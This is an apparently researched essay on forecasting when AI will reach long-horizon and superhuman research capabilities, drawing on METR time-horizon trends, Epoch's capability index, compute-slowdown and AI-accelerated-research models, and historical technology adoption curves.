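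A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to each task, like freelance contractors. An employee who already knew the project would often need less time, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of that employee's work.

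### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate,

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would reach a work-month of 167 hours after 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, in September 2027. It would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, in autumn 2028. With the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, the two milestones would take about 18 and 44 months, which moves the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

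The doubling time has been falling for several years. Redwood Research put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is superexponential. Growth since then has been faster than that exponential. It may slow again if much of the gain came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that developers cannot repeat, or it may keep speeding up. Using a constant doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) assumes that growth will neither slow nor speed up.

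Other readings of the same record give slower rates. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours by November 2026 took 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At that rate, the waits would be about 11 and 26 months. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November means one doubling every eight months. But METR added harder tasks in between, so that comparison mixes progress with a change of test and is weak evidence of a slowdown.

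Choosing a target horizon is a judgement, since no particular horizon marks the arrival of AGI. OpenAI's goals give one rough guide. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's trend would put the 50% horizon at about 600 hours by then, or between three and four work-months. If the job required a horizon ten times longer, reaching it would take another 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the current rate and nearly two at the older one.

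Work that splits into independent pieces does not count as long on this scale. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most year-long projects split this way, an AI with a much shorter horizon could finish them, given a good plan. The AI Futures Project's model also requires a target horizon, and then adds the effect of AI speeding up its own research.

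### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizon covers mainly software work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) instead combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so models that took different tests can be compared. An Epoch AI data insight from September 2026 found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose more slowly before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

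Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of progress at the recent rate, and the score was above the trend. Epoch calls it a single data point. Still, the ECI and METR's time horizons both show faster progress since late 2024, so the speed-up is less likely to come only from METR's choice of tasks.

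The index alone cannot give a date, because no score on it corresponds to human-level work. It also averages over uneven skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that when GPT-6 Astra first took the lead, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. Three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

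A more basic objection to both scales, made in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so a straight line on a chart need not mean steady progress in the underlying ability. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

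This weakens the older part of METR's trend more than the recent part. The best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. The easy stretch therefore cannot explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours. Difficulty may rise unevenly again among tasks that take several weeks or months, but nobody has tested enough of them to know.

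### If compute growth slows

Horizons and compute grew together from 2019 to 2025, and the previous section gave reasons to expect compute growth to slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to horizons. They begin with

growth in horizon = e × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic gain)

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm, and e measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Their main assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and not on the supply of researchers, human or AI. This rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They also assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, and that e stays constant. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute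 growth, so if one halves, the other does too.

To check that e is constant, they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. They measured the Llama horizons directly and inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. They estimated e at about 0.45, meaning that doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%. A single slope fitted the data well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

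They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute follows its historical trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would reach a work-month in about 2030 if it doubled every seven months, so a seven-year delay implies a date around 2037. The 80% horizon is delayed more because it starts shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow period. If e falls as compute grows, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

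Relaxing the assumption about researchers changes the result little as long as the researchers are human. With OpenAI's staff added as a second input to research, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers would change the result more if their numbers grew much faster than staff.

The model's slowdown begins around 2028, so until then it predicts a doubling roughly every seven months. The table starts from GPT-5 in August 2025 and compares that path with METR's measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

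| Date | 50% horizon on a seven-month doubling | Best measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.3 hours | 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 4.1 hours | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 10.5 hours | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |

The slowdown remains untested, but the fixed ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has not held. Horizons now grow almost twice as fast as before, while growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023, when it was about 6-fold a year. If e were still 0.45 and training compute grew 5-fold a year, a 3.6-month doubling would require algorithms to improve about 30-fold a year, compared with the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. More likely, reinforcement learning lengthens horizons on checkable tasks by more than Whitfill and colleagues' slope allows for.

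With the newer figures, the same kind of slowdown has a smaller effect. Suppose horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until the start of 2028, when the growth rates of compute and horizons both halve. The 50% horizon would then be about 355 hours, already past a work-month, and would reach a work-year in mid-2029 instead of autumn 2028. Only much longer horizons or higher reliability would be delayed by several years.

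### The difficulty of testing longer tasks

AI has become too capable for METR's original tests to measure well. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. It therefore had to build longer tasks, and timing people on those is expensive. Having three people attempt a work-month task would take about 500 paid hours, and a work-year task would take 6,000, even if all of them succeeded. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

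Because there are few tasks at the top of the range, results depend more on how the analyst handles the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that a systematic error in them could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

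These errors have little effect on the date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate, and a 10% change in the doubling time moves the work-year date by about two months. A bias in how METR assigned tasks could matter more. If it gave harder tasks to more skilled people, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

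Kinniment and colleagues' full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is especially true of work without a checkable answer. Their update added some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings can show improvement but not a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

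### From tests to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR also rejects that reading. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

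Tests on actual work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

OpenAI has published internal figures on its agents, which completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

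At 80% reliability the gap looks wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with those that forecasters infer from ECI scores. For the best models in September, the scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which would make them about 12 and 9 minutes.

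Part of that gap comes from the conversion. METR's November measurement of up to 27 hours was at 50% reliability. If the leading model's success falls off as steeply as GPT-5's did as tasks get longer, its 80% horizon is only about five hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. Naam also responds to critics who say some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. This could matter a good deal at high reliability. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to score 80%.

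People who expect rapid change can treat the gap as a delay. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by orders of magnitude. If real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, a tenfold gap delays the date by about a year at the current rate. The table shows when the horizon would reach a work-month and a work-year from each starting point, counting from November 2026.

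| Starting point | Work-month, doubling every 3.6 months | Work-month, every 7 months | Work-year, every 3.6 months | Work-year, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests at 50%: 27 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 |
| OpenAI's research tasks at 50%: about 2.5 hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2029 | 2032 |
| OpenAI's internal work at 80%: about 12 minutes | 2029 | 2032 | 2030 | 2034 |

Naam doubts that real work is on the same trend, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, even the later dates in the table are too early. But four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks staff give to agents probably change as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, which could hold down the success rate even as the agents get better.

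## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolating compute or time horizons means assuming that progress will continue at the same rate as when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing share of that research, which can change the rate. Better AI finds better algorithms, which produce more capable AI, which takes over more of the research. Forecasters who expect radical change within a few years usually rely on this feedback loop. Skeptics point out that research also needs compute for experiments, and that each discovery tends to make the next one harder.

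### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Most models of the loop use an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of S = k × L^a × C^c ÷ S^b

S is software efficiency, the same quantity as the algorithmic gain in a compute forecast. L is research labour from people and AI, C is the compute available for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponents a and c set how much faster progress goes with more labour or more compute. Dividing by S^b represents diminishing returns. If b is 0.5, for example, software that is four times as efficient takes twice as much research to keep improving at the same rate.

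Before AI helped, growth in staff and compute roughly offset the diminishing returns, and software improved at a fairly steady rate. Suppose AI does all the research, and its labour grows in proportion to S because more efficient software lets more copies run on the same chips. If experiment compute stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(a − b), so growth accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if a is smaller. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, each doubling of S takes 13% less time than the one before. With b at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% more time.

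If AI does only part of the research, labour grows more slowly than S, say as S^m, and acceleration requires a × m to exceed b. Even when the feedback loop fades, software keeps improving as long as companies add compute and staff, so AI can bring a date forward without causing an explosion.

### Davidson's model and AI 2027

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, added this loop to Cotra's framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He thought effective compute would probably be growing more than 5-fold a year by then, and might grow 100-fold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at 5-fold growth and two years at 100-fold growth.

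Davidson expected AI research to go about 1.3 times as fast once AI automated 20% of its tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. In his simulations, this speedup shortened the whole interval by a factor of about 2.5. Assuming AGI comes by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that the interval would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three.

Those figures depend heavily on the factor of 10,000. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute might take AI from doing very little to doing everything. But computers already far outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, so AI might automate the first fifth of cognitive work long before the last. Davidson gave weight to both arguments.

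The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up AI research inside one company, which goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, had later medians for AGI, 2028 and the early 2030s respectively, according to the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would move the same events to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

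### The AI Futures Model and METR's alternative

In December 2025 the group replaced the forecast behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. In the model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, and AI with superhuman research taste speeds up progress further. The original version estimated when an automated coder would arrive from the time horizon it would need. Lifland set this horizon at about 125 years, and Kokotajlo set it at three years with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032.

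Thomas Kwa of METR found that the automated coder's date swings from 2028 to 2049 depending on the parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. A simple calculation shows the effect. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and it would take about 19 doublings to reach 125 years of 2,000 working hours each. If every doubling takes 5.5 months, that happens in 2034. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it happens in 2029, and if each takes 10% more, in 2049. A few years of noisy measurements are not enough to tell which of these cases is right.

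The AI Futures Project argues that doublings of the time horizon must eventually get easier, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. A physicist who commented on the December model disagreed, arguing that nobody spends more than a career on a task, so a horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, and steady exponential growth could reach it. This much shorter required horizon would offset some of the delay from slower growth.

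In February 2026 Kwa published a model that has eight parameters and does not use a time horizon. It uses the growth equation above but replaces L with L ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the effective amount of human labour is multiplied by ten when f reaches 90% and by a hundred when it reaches 99%.

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and would follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute grew. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, raising f from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 37.5% to 99% takes 6.3 orders of magnitude more. Kwa started with software improving 5-fold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grew 13-fold a year. At that rate, f would reach 99% in late 2031. The full simulation, which includes a slowdown in compute after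 2029 and the extra research from automation, gives a median of about 2032.

Kwa's parameter ranges rule out an explosion driven by software alone. As f approaches 100%, a × m is at most about 0.23, while b is at least 0.3, so the feedback loop fades unless compute keeps growing. With a at about 0.2, near the middle of its range, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.6-fold. Compute in the model grows roughly a thousandfold by 2035, which by itself raises research output about a hundredfold. A date in the early 2030s therefore requires the chips to supply that compute, but not runaway growth.

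Kwa called the model deliberately conservative because its AI never automates every task or develops superhuman research taste. The date was most sensitive to diminishing returns and to how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Only pessimistic values for both pushed the median date past 2036.

### Revisions in April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project first revised its model's forecasts in April, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were growing faster than either had expected, so Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

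In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes a simple version, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2-fold, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20-fold. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

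That date depends on a starting value that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold uplift in an April survey, which would give September 2027. A METR trial found an uplift of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, the higher of which would give May 2029, though METR thought selection effects had biased the result downwards. The August revision made the group's forecasts only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

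### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Much stronger evidence appeared on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and had interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

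The main measurement was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, then began rising by about 29, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that the rate had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

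METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues converted this guess into an estimate that AI's help makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is close to both 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8, or 1.74) and 1 plus 80% of the measured 90% increase (1.72). With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the estimate would run from 1.2 to 2.4.

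### Why forecasters were surprised

A 1.7-fold acceleration requires far more than the 2-fold coding uplift that Kokotajlo had assumed in August, even though the number is smaller. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a full doubling would require. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and larger training runs, and faster research speeds up only the algorithmic improvements. If training compute supplies between a third and a half of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.

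Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs about a 10-fold gain. She compares this to each researcher getting ten days of work done every day, a much larger change than giving each researcher nine colleagues.

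The same steps explain why the probability of a 1.7-fold or greater acceleration by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive one. Without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, a 1.7-fold acceleration takes roughly 4 to 6 times as much research labour. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, coding uplift would reach only about 2.5-fold by November. Even if AI had sped up the rest of research as much as coding, overall progress would have been only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

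METR's estimate also conflicts with Kwa's simpler model. A 10-fold gain in labour would mean that AI had automated 90% of research tasks by October 2026. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges and the initial growth rate, the model reaches that level in about 2029, and even the fastest settings give spring 2027. Either automation is well ahead of both models, or AI has contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed.

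### Dates for the superhuman AI researcher

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate seriously and used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They regard a 1.7-fold speedup as about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Method | Date | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further acceleration |
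| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further acceleration |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The later date relies on staff estimates |
| Davidson's newer "toy model" | 2027 | Assumes software progress can run away without more chips |
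| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | Keeps only runs that were very unlikely beforehand |

These dates are close together partly because the methods share evidence. Most rely on data from a single company over about a year, and two use the same staff estimates. The February date is also doubtful because it depends on discarding every run that misses an observation. That is sensible if the model is sound and only its parameters are uncertain. But if the model has the wrong structure, or METR's figure is too high, the surviving runs combine unusual parameter values for no good reason. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the model predicted later dates. They could not establish why the original model had been wrong.

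Their forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

Some people who share the group's concerns still think its date is too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down. He also warns that small errors in an accelerating trend can change the predicted date a lot.

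### How strong is the public evidence?

Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of METR's case. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its grounds for ruling out training compute. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

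The gap between public and private evidence was already an issue in August, when Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that statement gave an estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this case, the public statement made the acceleration look smaller than the private evidence suggested.

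Staff estimates are public but hard to interpret. Cotra cites informal reports by Anthropic employees of about 12-fold uplift as some support. But METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In one METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about as much.

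Data on code output suggest a smaller gain. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of research and the other half has not sped up, the gain in research labour is the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. If the newer code also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same work, the gain falls to about 2.1-fold. By Cotra's reasoning, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. These figures do not support a 10-fold gain, though they predate METR's estimate by several months, and AI may have sped up the other half of research too.

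### Other causes of the acceleration

Anthropic's acceleration may also have followed a similar one at OpenAI. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, which came from large-scale reinforcement learning, so the same method might explain Anthropic's acceleration a year later.

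Other measurements fit this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability metrics, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's own estimate fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year, whereas continuing automation should make them rise faster. One year of data is not enough to tell which is happening.

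Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI is helping but argues that METR overstates its contribution. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI about 44% of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

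On that estimate, AI alone would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7. The extra experiment compute is partly a consequence of AI's help, so someone describing the past year could reasonably count it as part of AI's contribution. A forecast needs to treat the two separately, though, because AI labour can multiply as software improves, while experiment compute depends on chip production, which grows only 2.5-fold a year. Once a company cannot increase its share of those chips, it loses that part of the acceleration, even if its AI researchers keep improving. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so this limit probably matters more for forecasts about 2028 and later.

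### Tests of AI doing research

Direct tests avoid some of these problems by giving AI a research problem and comparing the result with human work. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports preliminary results from one such test, run by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable results. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI research taste improves by about 10%, while Kokotajlo kept his, which was already higher. Halstead took the result as a sign that human-level coding was also nearer.

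Better research taste would ease the shortage of experiment compute, because a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from the same chips. To help in this way, AI would need better taste than the experts at AI companies, who already choose the experiments. Skill at solving assigned problems also doesn't establish that a model can choose worthwhile ones.

AI performance also depends heavily on how easily the work can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software engineering tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a third to half as long as on METR's. METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks. An AI company could therefore see rapid gains in everything it can score automatically while still relying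 on people to choose research directions and recognize bad results.

A superhuman AI researcher would also have to do that work. P-Zero's checkable tasks capture only part of it, and when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The faster progress in research taste therefore supports a date in 2027 or 2028 only if it carries over to work without a checkable answer.

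## Estimating how long adoption takes

The dates so far are for events inside AI companies. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2027 while most offices, hospitals and factories went on as before. How long that lasted would depend on how fast people adopted what it made possible. To estimate this delay from history, a forecaster chooses earlier technologies that resemble AI, measures how long each took to spread, fits a curve to those records, and starts the curve on the date a usable AI product goes on sale.

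An estimate of adoption time can depend as much on the starting date as on the technology chosen. The adoption of steam power could be dated from Newcomen's engine in 1712, Watt's patent in 1769, or the high-pressure engines of about 1800. AI adoption could likewise be dated from the first neural networks, the first large language models, ChatGPT in 2022, or some future product that can do a whole job.

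### The S-curve

Use of a new technology usually grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer non-users remain. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve, here as a function of time:

share in use = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the date when use reaches half the ceiling, and k is the growth constant. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of e^k each year. That ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% use and 9 to 1 at 90%, so it must grow 81-fold in between. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 ÷ k years.

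If that takes 30 years, k is 0.146 and the ratio grows 16% a year. If it takes eight years, k is 0.549 and the ratio grows 73% a year. Suppose a product that can do most office work goes on sale at the start of 2028, and businesses immediately give it 1% of the work it could do.

| Share of that work done by AI | 30-year curve | 8-year curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2044 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2059 | 2036 |
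| 90% | 2074 | 2040 |

A three-year error in the product date moves every entry by three years, but choosing the wrong curve moves the halfway date by 23 years. The starting share also matters. If businesses began by giving the product 5% of the work, the slow curve would shift about 11 years earlier and the fast curve about three.

### Steam, electricity and computers

The best-known case for a slow curve is the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half around 1920. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth constant of 0.14 per year, so adoption takes 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The curve gives 78% for 1929, very close to the actual figure.

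David's explanation matters more for AI than the number. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. This required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, but the old factories still had years of useful life.

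Steam took even longer. Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, estimated in 2004 that it added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, about eighty years after Watt's patent.

Countries have adopted later technologies sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The average fell from 130 years for spinning spindles to 47 for electricity, 36 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. *How do new technologies diffuse* added newer digital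 and energy technologies and found an average lag of 41 years and the same decline.

Comin and Mestieri measure how late a technology arrives in a country, which they infer from how far the country's growth curve for that technology sits to the right of other countries' curves. In their fitted trend, this lag shrinks by about 1% for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 65 years. Extending the trend to a technology invented in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years. But ChatGPT reached most of the world within months, so AI has already passed the arrival stage almost everywhere.

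Depth of use, measured separately, shows the opposite trend. Countries outside the West used a typical technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. Technologies have come to arrive much faster over two centuries, but poorer countries have not caught up in how much they use them. The internet's six years measures arrival, so it is the wrong measurement for forecasting how long AI will need to change work.

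Comin and Mestieri also chose major technologies with records in many countries, which leaves out those that failed. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, lists the Segway, virtual reality and 3D printers among technologies that have mostly failed to catch on so far. The historical lags therefore apply to AI only if it proves as useful as electricity or cars.

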